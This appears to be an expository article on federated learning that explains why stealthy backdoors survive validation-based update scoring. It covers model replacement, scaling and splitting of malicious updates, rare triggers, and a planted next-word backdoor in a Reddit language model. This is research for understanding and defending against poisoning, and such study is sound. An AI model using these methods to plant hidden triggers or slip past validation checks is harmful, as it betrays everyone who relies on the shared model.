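# Why stealthy federated backdoors pass validation-based update scoring

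## Validation scoring and backdoors in federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The usual example is a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own messages, and a central server combines the results. Several hospitals could train a diagnostic model in the same way without sharing patient records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

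In federated learning, the server never sees the training data held by participants, called clients. This protects privacy but prevents the server from checking whether a client has trained honestly. A malicious client can send back changes that plant a backdoor in the shared model, making it produce an output of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs while working normally on everything else. As a precaution, the server can test each client's changes on its own correctly labelled data and reject those that make the model worse. This validation-based scoring catches many bad contributions, but it often misses backdoors.

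### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a set $S$ of clients, usually a small random fraction of them all, and sends each one the current global model, a long list of weights $w$. Client $i$ starts from $w$, trains for a few passes over its own $n_i$ examples, and arrives at new weights $w_i$. The difference $\delta_i = w_i - w$ is the client's update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

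$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,\delta_i$$

Here $n_S$ is the total number of examples held by the selected clients. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) use this form in *Attack of the Tails*. McMahan and colleagues averaged the clients' models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the fractions add up to one. The new model then goes to a new selection of clients, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

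With ten clients holding equal amounts of data, each update moves the global model by a tenth of the update's length. A single unusual update therefore loses most of its effect in the average unless the sender scales it up beforehand to compensate, a step known as model replacement. Plain averaging offers no protection against this scaling. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that a single compromised client can move an ordinary mean to any value the attacker chooses.

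### Turning a validation set into a decision

A clean validation set is a set of correctly labelled, trigger-free examples held by the server. A validation score is a number the server gives an update based on the loss or accuracy the update produces on that set. (Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, so lower is better.) Methods differ in which model the server tests and how it uses the score.

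The simplest rule is a threshold on accuracy. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described it for a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts the result only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target $a^*$. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, carried the idea over to single updates. Their server adds one client's update, undiluted, to the global model and measures the accuracy of the result. It compares this with the accuracy of the model it would get by combining everyone else's updates, and it flags the client if

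$$\text{Acc}(w_{\text{others}}) - \text{Acc}(w + \delta_i) > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$, which may change over time. A large $\tau$ lets bad updates through, while a very small one catches honest clients whose data happen to be unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues were not really proposing a defence. They noted that standard federated learning includes no such check, and they added one to make life harder for the attack they were designing.

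Other thresholds depend on the previous round. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), the server accepts an update only if it keeps at least 90% of that round's accuracy scores on both ordinary and adversarially perturbed inputs. The defence also checks for stealthy compromise, based on how far the model's loss can be certified under small changes to the input.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, replaced the threshold with a ranking. They worked on distributed training in which each worker sends a gradient $u$ and the server takes a step of size $\gamma$ against it, so that $-\gamma u$ plays the part of the update. The score is

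$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u) - \rho\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on a small batch of clean examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss that the step would bring about. The last is a penalty on the size of the update, and the constant $\rho$ sets its weight. Suppose a step lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.85 and the gradient has a squared length of 20. With $\rho = 0.0005$, the value in the paper's experiments, the score is $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$. The reason for the penalty is that a faulty update does less harm if it is small, and honest updates cancel it more easily.

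The server sorts the $m$ candidates by score, drops the lowest $b$ and averages the rest. It draws the clean batch only after the updates have arrived, so a worker cannot tailor its update to those examples. Xie and colleagues used only four images per batch, and their convergence proof would allow one.

Fang and colleagues instead measured how an update affects the global model after the server combines it with the others. For each client, the server builds one global model with that client's update (A) and one without it (B). Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) computes $E_A - E_B$, the rise in validation error that the update causes. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) computes the same difference in loss, $L_A - L_B$. In both cases, the server discards the updates from the $c$ clients with the largest values, where $c$ is an upper limit on the number of attackers, and aggregates the rest.

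They tested the two rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and a validation set of 100 images. An attack tailored to the trimmed mean, an averaging rule that throws out the extreme values of each weight, raised the model's error from 0.12 to 0.23. LFR brought the error back to 0.12, but ERR only reduced it to 0.21. ERR probably did worse because error on 100 images changes in steps of a whole percentage point, which is too coarse to register one client among a hundred, whereas loss responds to small changes. Neither rule worked well with Krum, an aggregation rule that adopts a single client's model, one that lies close to its neighbours. The attack tailored to Krum raised the error from 0.14 to 0.72, and LFR only reduced it to 0.58. This may be because leaving out one client often doesn't change which model Krum picks, or leads it to pick a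 similar one.

In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) rate LFR among the stronger defences but object on practical grounds that a server cannot know how many attackers to expect. Under either of Fang and colleagues' rules, a server that sets $c$ to 20 will discard 20 updates even in a round when every client is honest. FedVal weights updates by a score that is partly computed class by class.

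Scoring on trusted clean data is still in use. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, evaluates a defence that combines the accuracy of each client's model on a clean "root" set with how closely the model's internal features and outputs resemble those of a model the server trained.

All of these methods assume that the server has suitable data, but federated learning is most attractive where such data are hard to get. McMahan and colleagues observe that the language of text messages differs a good deal from Wikipedia's, and that people's phone photos are unlike typical Flickr photos. Wang and colleagues add that collecting a clean set that represents the clients raises privacy problems.

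### Untargeted damage and backdoors

The ranking and rejection rules were designed to stop updates that damage the model's overall performance. Zeno guarantees that the average loss will still converge when workers send arbitrary values, whether because of a flipped bit in memory or an attack. One of its tests used photographs in ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and included faulty workers that trained with every label $k$ swapped for $9-k$. Fang and colleagues were defending against attacks that raise the error rate on all inputs until the model is useless, and they state that their work is limited to such untargeted attacks. An update that ruins the model in general will also ruin it on a random sample of ordinary inputs, so a clean validation set is a sensible way to detect it.

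Gu and colleagues formally define two goals for a backdoor attacker. The model must reach the accuracy $a^*$ that the user demands on validation data, and on inputs with some secret property it must give a different answer from an honestly trained model. Passing validation is therefore one of the attacker's requirements. In one demonstration, a street-sign detector classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, yet lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes backdoor attackers from untargeted attackers, who try to stop the global model from converging. A backdoor attacker is happy for the global model to converge and even to improve.

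In a paper on targeted attacks, Bhagoji and colleagues found that their accuracy check could expose a crude version of their own attack. They then changed the attacker's training objective to account for the check.

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that sets it off, and the target label is the output the attacker wants. Triggers take several forms, and the form affects whether a server could find examples of the trigger in its own data.

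- A **pixel-pattern trigger** is a mark that the attacker adds to the image, such as the small "x" in the corner of a handwritten digit in *BadNets*. The attacker has to alter the input both in training and when using the backdoor.
- A **semantic trigger** is a feature of the scene or the sentence itself, so the input needs no digital tampering. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds.
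- An **edge-case trigger** is a natural input so rare that it is unlikely to turn up in training or test data. Wang and colleagues used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes with the target label "truck".

The last two overlap, since a picture of a Southwest plane is also unaltered. Rarity defines an edge case. Wang and colleagues require each such input to have a probability of at most $p$ under the usual distribution of inputs, for some small $p > 0$. They exclude zero because inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect than ones in its tail.

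### Measuring attacks and defences

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its main-task accuracy and its attack success rate. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. A successful attacker keeps both high, while a defender wants high main-task accuracy and a low attack success rate.

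The attack success rate depends on how researchers choose the triggered inputs. For their image backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures containing the trigger, such as a green car, made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, and counted how many the model classified as birds. This measures how well the backdoor works on those three scenes better than it measures how well it works on green cars in general. The rate can also be above zero when an attack fails. When the same researchers added a pixel pattern to test images of every class, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

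Defences that flag individual clients need two more measures. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that the server flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags. Because honest clients normally far outnumber attackers, even a modest false positive rate means losing many honest updates. If two clients in a hundred are malicious, a detector that finds both with a false positive rate of 10% also discards about ten honest updates every round.

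False positives are hard to avoid because clients' data are usually non-IID. In statistics, IID samples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In federated learning, non-IID means that the clients' datasets differ in their mix of classes or content. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes differences in labels, features and quantity. Valadi and colleagues give the example of cars that collect driving data in the country or the city, and in different climates.

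An honest client that has seen only country roads may return a model that does worse on a mixed validation set and therefore scores lower, even though the system is meant to learn from such unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should, by design, accept local models with low accuracy for this reason. Existing detectors still have high false positive rates, which *FedSurrogate* (2026) attributes to differences between clients' data.

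### What the attacker and the server can do

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out the threat model that most of this literature follows. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. It chooses their training data, training procedure and settings such as the learning rate. It can also edit the trained weights before sending them and change tactics from round to round. It cannot control the server's aggregation rule or how honest clients train.

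Papers differ in how many clients the attacker controls. Bhagoji and colleagues allow exactly one malicious client, and Wang and colleagues report successful attacks with 0.5% to 1% of clients. Fang and colleagues use a much larger share, 20%, in their default experiments. Wang and colleagues also study a weaker attacker who can replace a client's data but must train in the prescribed way.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and trains against it. The attacker does not usually see the server's validation examples, but a compromised client normally holds data for the same task and can use that data to estimate how an update will score. The attacker can also wait, because deployed models often continue training after they have converged, which gives a malicious client repeated chances of selection.

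The server has a clean validation set and sees each client's update separately. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, so it cannot score clients individually. Per-client checks then require a different protocol, such as the one in *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), in which a group of computing nodes jointly tests each update on other clients' data without seeing either in the clear.

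## Why clean validation data carries so little signal

A validation score is an average over ordinary inputs, so it barely changes when a model behaves differently on a few rare inputs. Splitting the average into two parts shows how much it can change and which part matters to the attacker.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose the server draws its validation examples at random from some distribution, and a fraction $e$ of that distribution contains the trigger. Let $\Delta L$ be the change in expected loss when the server swaps the current model for the one it is testing. Then

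$$\Delta L = e\,\Delta L_{\text{trig}} + (1-e)\,\Delta L_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\text{trig}}$ is the average change on triggered inputs and $\Delta L_{\text{rest}}$ is the average change on all other inputs, both measured against the correct labels. The equation holds for any update, benign or malicious.

The first term contains all the damage the attacker intends. If the score counts errors, $\Delta L_{\text{trig}}$ is at most 1, so the term is at most $e$. A pixel pattern that only the attacker adds has $e = 0$, so the term is zero however reliably the pattern works. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is somewhat more sensitive because a confident mistake adds more than 1 to the loss. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a loss of about 9.2 on that input. With $e = 0.0005$, this still adds less than 0.005 to the average, about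 a tenth of the improvement in the Zeno example above.

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves the same bound for classifiers of molecules. Its idealised backdoored classifier outputs the target label whenever a molecule contains a certain substructure, and otherwise copies a clean classifier. The extra error on clean data is at most the probability that a molecule contains the substructure and has a true label other than the target, since the target label is correct for molecules already in the target class.

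The bound depends on the total probability of all triggered inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues define an edge case by the probability of each single input. These measures differ because many individually rare inputs can add up to a noticeable share of the data.

### Keeping the rest of the loss still

The second term depends on how well the attacker's model does its ordinary job. Attackers preserve this performance by training on a mixture of backdoor and clean data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64 and filled the remaining places with correctly labelled ones. Because the loss is never negative, the average over the 44 clean images can be at most 64/44, or about 1.45, times the average over the whole batch, so a low loss on the batch guarantees a low loss on its clean part. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*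 (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of this kind for training on $n$ examples of which one is malicious, with a factor of $1/(1-1/n)$, which is very close to 1 for any realistic $n$. The batch calculation concerns the attacker's own images, so it applies to the server's validation set only if the two are similar.

Peinemann and colleagues show that the second term can be exactly zero for linear models. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. If a feature is zero in all clean data, like a pixel that is always black, its weight has no effect on clean predictions. For example, if $x_2$ is always zero in clean data, the rules "positive if $x_1 > 0$" and "positive if $x_1 + 5x_2 > 0$" agree on every clean input. They disagree on $(-1, 1)$, where $x_1 = -1$ but $x_1 + 5x_2 = 4$. An attacker who knows of such an unused direction can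 place a malicious example there, and the best classifier trained with that example then makes the same clean predictions as the best one trained without it.

Real data rarely leave a direction completely empty, but an attacker can also use directions that are nearly empty. The statistical bounds in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) imply that triggered inputs disturb clean performance less when they lie farther from clean data. For a trigger of fixed size, the attack works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. The share of backdoor data in the training mixture also matters, because too much harms clean performance and too little leaves the backdoor weak.

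Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, trained an image classifier on two classes of photographs, with 5% of the training images mislabelled and marked with a 2×2-pixel patch in the corner. Clean accuracy rose as they made the training patch stronger. They attribute this to the model using less of its capacity on the poisoned images, because a strong patch is easy to recognise. Attack success, measured with a test patch of fixed strength, rose and then fell. For a family of simpler models, they prove that the poisoned solution approaches the unpoisoned one as the training trigger gets stronger. The backdoor's side effects can therefore approach zero, though these results don't suggest that a backdoor improves a model.

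A malicious update can still outscore honest ones if the attacker is better at the main task, for example because it has more clean data, a better mix of classes or a more careful training schedule. $\Delta L_{\text{rest}}$ is then negative. At $e = 0.0005$, a gain of just over 0.05 percentage points on ordinary inputs offsets getting every triggered input wrong. If the server ranks updates, the attacker may need some gain early in training, when honest updates lower the loss quickly and an update that left it unchanged would rank near the bottom. Close to convergence, honest updates improve the model very little, so an update that leaves the loss unchanged is good enough.

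### Green cars in a 1,000-image validation set

The first term is small in practice. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in it, or 0.05% of the images. If a server's validation data contain green cars in the same proportion and a backdoored model gets all of them wrong, those errors lower its overall accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

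On average, a validation set of 1,000 images contains 0.5 green cars, so the backdoor lowers accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. Measured accuracy also varies from one random sample of images to another, and the standard error measures this variation. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it with every test score. At 90% accuracy and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.95 points, about 19 times the average effect of the backdoor.

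Often there is no effect at all, because the sample contains no green car. The chance of this is $(1-e)^n$.

| Validation images | Expected green cars | Chance of none | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.95 points |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.30 points |

The server would need about 6,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one green car. Even then, one extra mistake in 6,000 would be hard to notice.

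The standard errors in the table overstate the server's difficulty, however. A server that tests an update compares two very similar models on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If $A$ and $B$ are the two models' marks on an image (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

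and the covariance removes much of the noise. Pairing is worth a good deal in other kinds of testing too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on a 164-question programming test for language models it cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8. Averaging over repeated answers brings it down to between 2 and 4, but an image classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so the server has no such noise to average away.

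Suppose that 2% of predictions flip between right and wrong for benign reasons, equally often in each direction. The variance of the difference is then about 0.02 per image, and the standard error on 1,000 images is $\sqrt{0.02/1000}$, or 0.45 points. Without pairing, it would be 1.34 points. Pairing therefore cuts the noise by two-thirds, but the remaining noise is still nine times the effect the server needs to detect.

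A larger validation set would help, but it would have to be enormous. For a test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates and catches 80% of backdoored ones, the number of images needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.02}{0.0005^2} \approx 495{,}000$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two rates. This is more than eight times the size of CIFAR-10. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the requirement to about 1.2 million images.

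Even these figures overstate how well the server can detect a backdoor. Honest clients have different data, so some of their models differ in true accuracy by more than 0.05 points. The calculation ignores these differences because it assumes that an honest update leaves true accuracy unchanged and that all the noise comes from the choice of images. More validation images would measure the differences more precisely but wouldn't reduce them. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's update gains no accuracy on the other 99.95% of images.

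The backdoor has a huge effect on accuracy for green cars, but the other validation images dilute it. On a set of 30 green cars, an honest model with 90% accuracy would get about 27 right, and a perfectly backdoored one would get none. If the server's operator knew to test green cars, a few dozen pictures could reveal the backdoor.

### Leaving clean outputs exactly unchanged

Wang and colleagues go further than the argument from averages by proving a result about individual points. Under certain conditions, someone can change a network's weights so that it misclassifies a chosen set of points while its outputs on a fixed set of clean points stay exactly the same. Their Theorem 1 covers fully connected ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and every layer except the last sets negative results to zero. The theorem assumes that adversarial examples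 exist for the chosen points, meaning that a small change to each point makes the original network output the target label.

The proof changes a single layer with weight matrix $W$. Let $x_j$ be the list of numbers that enters this layer when the network processes point $j$, and let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the list for the adversarially altered version of the same point. The attacker wants a new matrix $W'$ such that

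$$W'x_j = Wx_j \ \text{ for every clean point,} \qquad W'x_j = W\tilde{x}_j \ \text{ for every backdoor point}$$

All the other layers keep their old weights. The later layers receive the same numbers as before for a clean point, so the output is identical. When the input is a backdoor point, they receive the numbers that the adversarial example would have produced, and the network outputs the target label even though the input is unaltered.

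Writing $\Delta = W' - W$ turns these conditions into linear equations. $\Delta x_j$ must be zero for each clean point and $W(\tilde{x}_j - x_j)$ for each backdoor point. Stack all the $x_j$ as the rows of a matrix $X$. If $XX^\top$ is invertible, the equations have a solution, and the smallest one satisfies

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of backdoor points, $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the size of the adversarial alterations and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $X$. (The bound also assumes that no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1.) A small $\rho$ means that some of the points look almost like combinations of others by the time they reach this layer, and the change to the weights may then have to be large. A matching lower bound shows that the change must grow as a backdoor point gets closer to a clean one, which is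 a reason for attackers to choose unusual inputs.

The attacker uses adversarial examples only to keep the change small. When $XX^\top$ is invertible, they could instead make a picture of a plane produce the same numbers as a picture of a real truck, but this would probably require a larger change.

Invertibility is a demanding condition because it requires the layer to be at least as wide as the total number of clean and backdoor points. $X$ has one row for each point and one column for each input to the layer. With $N$ points and $d$ inputs, $XX^\top$ is an $N \times N$ matrix whose rank is at most $d$, so it can be invertible only if $N \le d$.

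Suppose, for example, that a layer has three inputs, and that it receives two clean points as $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and a backdoor point as $(1,1,1)$. The attacker can give the backdoor point any output by changing the weights on the third input, and the clean outputs stay the same because both clean points have a zero there. With a third clean point at $(0,1,1)$, any change to the weights would change the output for at least one clean point.

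The CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues attacked ends in a layer with 512 inputs, so the theorem can cover at most 512 points at that layer. That is enough for the 100 validation images that Fang and colleagues used plus up to 412 backdoor points, but not for a validation set of 1,000. It is also too few for Wang and colleagues' own attack on this network, which trained on 784 backdoor images, counting rotated copies. The earlier layers are mostly convolutional, so they reuse the same weights across the image, and the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them.

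Invertibility is sufficient for such a backdoor, but not necessary. Ten thousand clean images might still leave one direction in a 512-input layer unused, and the attacker could use that direction as in the linear case. If clean images use a direction only slightly, changing the weights there disturbs the clean outputs only slightly, so accuracy normally stays within the threshold.

A more practical limitation is that the attacker needs to know the clean points to solve the equations, and the server does not share its validation images. Matching outputs exactly on the attacker's own images does not guarantee a match on the server's, though the outputs will often be close if the images are similar. Theorem 1 therefore shows only that harmless-looking weights exist for a small, known test set, and the case against larger, hidden test sets rests on the statistical argument.

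Cryptography gives a stronger guarantee with no condition on width. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier and tests it on held-out applications. The supplier can build in a check for a digital signature, so that slight changes to an application get it approved, but only someone with the secret key can work out which changes to make. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure that only queries the classifier can find any input on which it differs from the same classifier without the backdoor. The result doesn't automatically carry over to federated learning, where the server fixes the network's architecture and a client can only propose new weights, but it rules out any general promise that enough testing will expose a backdoor.

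Wang and colleagues also prove that checking whether a ReLU network agrees with a given reference function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. This matters less in practice because typical networks may be easier to check than the worst case, and a server has no perfect reference function to compare against.

### What the argument depends on

The argument has four premises, some more important than others: triggered inputs are rare or absent in the server's data, the model has spare capacity, the attacker trains on both the main task and the backdoor, and honest updates have noisy scores.

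The trigger's rarity matters most. The number of images needed is inversely proportional to $e^2$, so if green cars made up 1% of the data instead of 0.05%, the paired test above would need about 1,200 images instead of 495,000. An ordinary validation set would then be a reasonable defence against that backdoor. Honest clients also have a chance to undo the attack when the trigger is common. Wang and colleagues distributed correctly labelled edge-case examples among honest clients and found that the attack weakened in all five of their tasks as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples.

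Spare capacity lets a model learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a "memorization capacity" for two-class classifiers. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on practically all real data. For linear classifiers with $d$ inputs whose data occupy only $s$ dimensions, it is at least $d - s$. The paper proves that a backdoor attack of the kind it studies is possible if this capacity, counted over the triggers open to the attacker, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. The capacity is zero, for example, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin and whose data fill a solid convex region.

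Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that don't reduce accuracy on clean data, though. A federated attacker would accept a loss of 0.05 points, which validation would probably miss. Shrinking the model does make the attack harder. Wang and colleagues found it more difficult to plant a backdoor in a version of their image classifier with layers half as wide, and easier in a widened one. In a text model that judges sentiment, the backdoor was easy to plant when the internal dimension was 100 or 200 and harder at 50 or 25. The smaller models were also worse at their main task, so a server that shrank its model for protection would lose accuracy.

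Attackers who neglect the main task are easy to catch. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a pixel-pattern backdoor, they also needed 20,000 clean images. With fewer, the model classified most inputs as birds and would have failed almost any accuracy check. The second term can also grow if the attacker scales up its update and the server tests the enlarged version, since a model that performs well at the attacker's trained weights may not perform well farther out in the same direction.

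Variation among honest clients' scores can hide a backdoor when the server's validation data contains a few triggered inputs. If all clients had similar data and trained in the same way, their scores would be close together, and a server with a very large validation set could set a threshold tight enough to detect a drop of 0.05 points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured far larger differences among honest clients with unbalanced data. If the validation data contains no triggered inputs, the backdoor doesn't lower the score, so less variation among honest clients would help only against an attacker whose update did poorly on the main task.

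## Model replacement against accuracy checks

An attacker who controls a single client must make a backdoor survive averaging and pass the server's check. These aims conflict because an update scaled up to survive averaging may perform poorly on clean data, even if the averaged model performs well. Bagdasaryan et al. developed model replacement, and both they and Bhagoji et al. examined whether an accuracy check would stop it.

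### Scaling an update to survive averaging

The simplest attack is to train on backdoored data and send the resulting update unscaled. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, this failed with one malicious client in one round, because averaging cancelled most of the malicious update and the global model soon lost the rest. Model replacement instead aims to replace the global model with a backdoored model the attacker has already trained.

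The server in these experiments computes

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i$$

where $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ is the number selected in the round and $\eta$ is a global learning rate that controls how far the server moves. Setting $\eta = n/m$ gives a plain average. The image experiment used $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, so the server moved only a tenth of the way to the average of the clients' models.

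Let $w_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoored model. Setting $w^{\text{next}} = w_{\text{bd}}$ and solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$\delta_{\text{att}} = \frac{n}{\eta}(w_{\text{bd}} - w) - \sum_{\text{others}}\delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}(w_{\text{bd}} - w)$$

The attacker cannot see the other clients' updates, so it leaves their sum out of its calculation. This barely affects the attack near convergence, when honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel. The scaling factor $n/\eta$ was 100 in both of the paper's tasks. If a weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the backdoored one, the attacker submits $0.50 + 100 \times 0.03 = 3.50$, and the server's formula brings it back to about 0.53.

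An attacker who does not know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor each round until the backdoor shows up in the global model. The factor does not have to be exact. Smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy in the word-prediction task, and larger ones did not break the global model's accuracy.

Since $w_{\text{bd}}$ is about to become the global model, it has to do the main task well. For images, the attacker trained it on the mixed batches described in the previous section. The attacker also used a lower learning rate than honest clients, starting at 0.05 instead of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 every two passes over the data. This kept $w_{\text{bd}}$ close to the current global model.

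### Results on images and Reddit posts

The image task used CIFAR-10, with the training data divided unevenly among the 100 clients. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. Besides green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried cars with racing stripes (21 images in the dataset) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12 images). Only malicious clients had training images of these cars, which made the backdoor last longer.

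The word-prediction experiment used 83,293 Reddit users as clients and selected 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The attacker appended the trigger sentence to ordinary text sequences and computed the loss only on the final word, so training changed little else in the model. The experiment measured main-task accuracy on a separate set of 5,034 posts.

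In both tasks, one malicious update in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. Backdoor accuracy then declined as honest training continued. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car backdoor, perhaps because green cars are more like the honest clients' images. Even a weak word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

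An attacker who controlled several clients could renew the backdoor whenever the server selected one of them. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients did as well as ordinary data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, about eight malicious users among more than 80,000 were enough to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds.

A single update could also carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained on ten trigger sentences at once, the next global model reached at least 90% accuracy on each, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. However, the extra backdoors gave the update a larger norm, which made it easier to detect.

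### Which model the server tests

These accuracy figures are for the global model after averaging. A server that scores clients individually might instead test the attacker's raw submission, $w + 100(w_{\text{bd}} - w)$, which lies a hundred times as far from the global model $w$ as $w_{\text{bd}}$ does.

Near convergence, the main-task loss is almost flat around $w$, so for small steps it rises with the square of the distance from $w$. Suppose $w_{\text{bd}}$ has a clean loss 0.0001 higher than $w$, which is too little for any server to notice. If the loss kept rising this way, scaling the update by 100 would multiply the rise by 10,000, to 1.0, and almost any accuracy check would catch it. These figures are only illustrative, because real loss surfaces don't follow this curve over long distances. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that submissions with smaller scaling factors were more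 accurate on the main task.

The methods described earlier differ in how much they expose the attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues' check and Zeno both test the raw submission. Zeno also penalizes an update's size, and scaling the update by 100 multiplies that penalty by 10,000, so Zeno would probably drop it regardless of its loss on clean data. Fang and colleagues' rejection rules compare only aggregated models, so they never test the scaled submission on its own.

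If the server tests only the aggregate, as it must under secure aggregation, it is testing something close to $w_{\text{bd}}$, and the loss decomposition in the previous section applies directly. The server can still measure more than overall accuracy on the aggregate, however, and BaFFLe, a defence discussed later, detects model replacement from changes in the errors for each class.

Many servers clip updates, shortening any whose length exceeds a bound. Clipping weakens a single malicious update but also makes it harder to detect by accuracy. It keeps the update's direction, so testing the clipped version means testing a model part of the way along the same line. If clipping reduced the scaling factor from 100 to 5 in the example above, the rise in loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.0025. The update would then easily pass an accuracy check, but it would move the global model only a twentieth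 of the way to $w_{\text{bd}}$.

Attackers can compensate for clipping by controlling more clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with random noise in rounds of 1,000 clients. The backdoor remained effective when at least 5% of the clients were malicious, although some trigger sentences worked much better than others. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

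The choice of backdoor also affects how large the update must be. In the same word-prediction task, replacing "is" in the trigger sentence with the much rarer word "tastes" halved the length of the update needed, from 53.3 to 26.7. Rare triggers are therefore easier to plant, and they are also less likely to appear in validation data.

### Accuracy auditing and honest clients

Bagdasaryan and colleagues discuss accuracy checks in an appendix under the name "accuracy auditing". They accept that scaling may damage the submitted model and that rejecting updates with abnormally low accuracy is a plausible defence. They respond that the attacker can split the update. If the server selects five malicious clients in the same round, each can send a fifth of it, which cuts the scaling factor from 100 to 20. In the rough calculation above, the rise in loss for each submission would fall from 1.0 to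 0.04.

In a word-prediction test, the attacker split the backdoored update among five malicious clients in a round of 100. The submissions kept normal main-task accuracy while the global model reached high backdoor accuracy. Results varied by backdoor sentence. For some sentences, the backdoored model was almost identical to the global model, while for others it had to move farther away to reach full backdoor accuracy. The attacker also needs the server to select all five clients in the same round. If the server randomly selects 100 clients from about 80,000, this would almost never happen for an attacker who controls only a handful.

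On CIFAR-10, the problem was instead that honest clients failed the audit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of training starting from round 10,000, when the global model was already 91% accurate. They expected this to favour the audit, because local models become more like the global model as training converges. Even so, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy, equivalent to guessing among ten classes, at least once, though none did so every time. The researchers blame unbalanced local data and a high local learning rate, which together let a few passes of training overwrite much of what the global model had learned.

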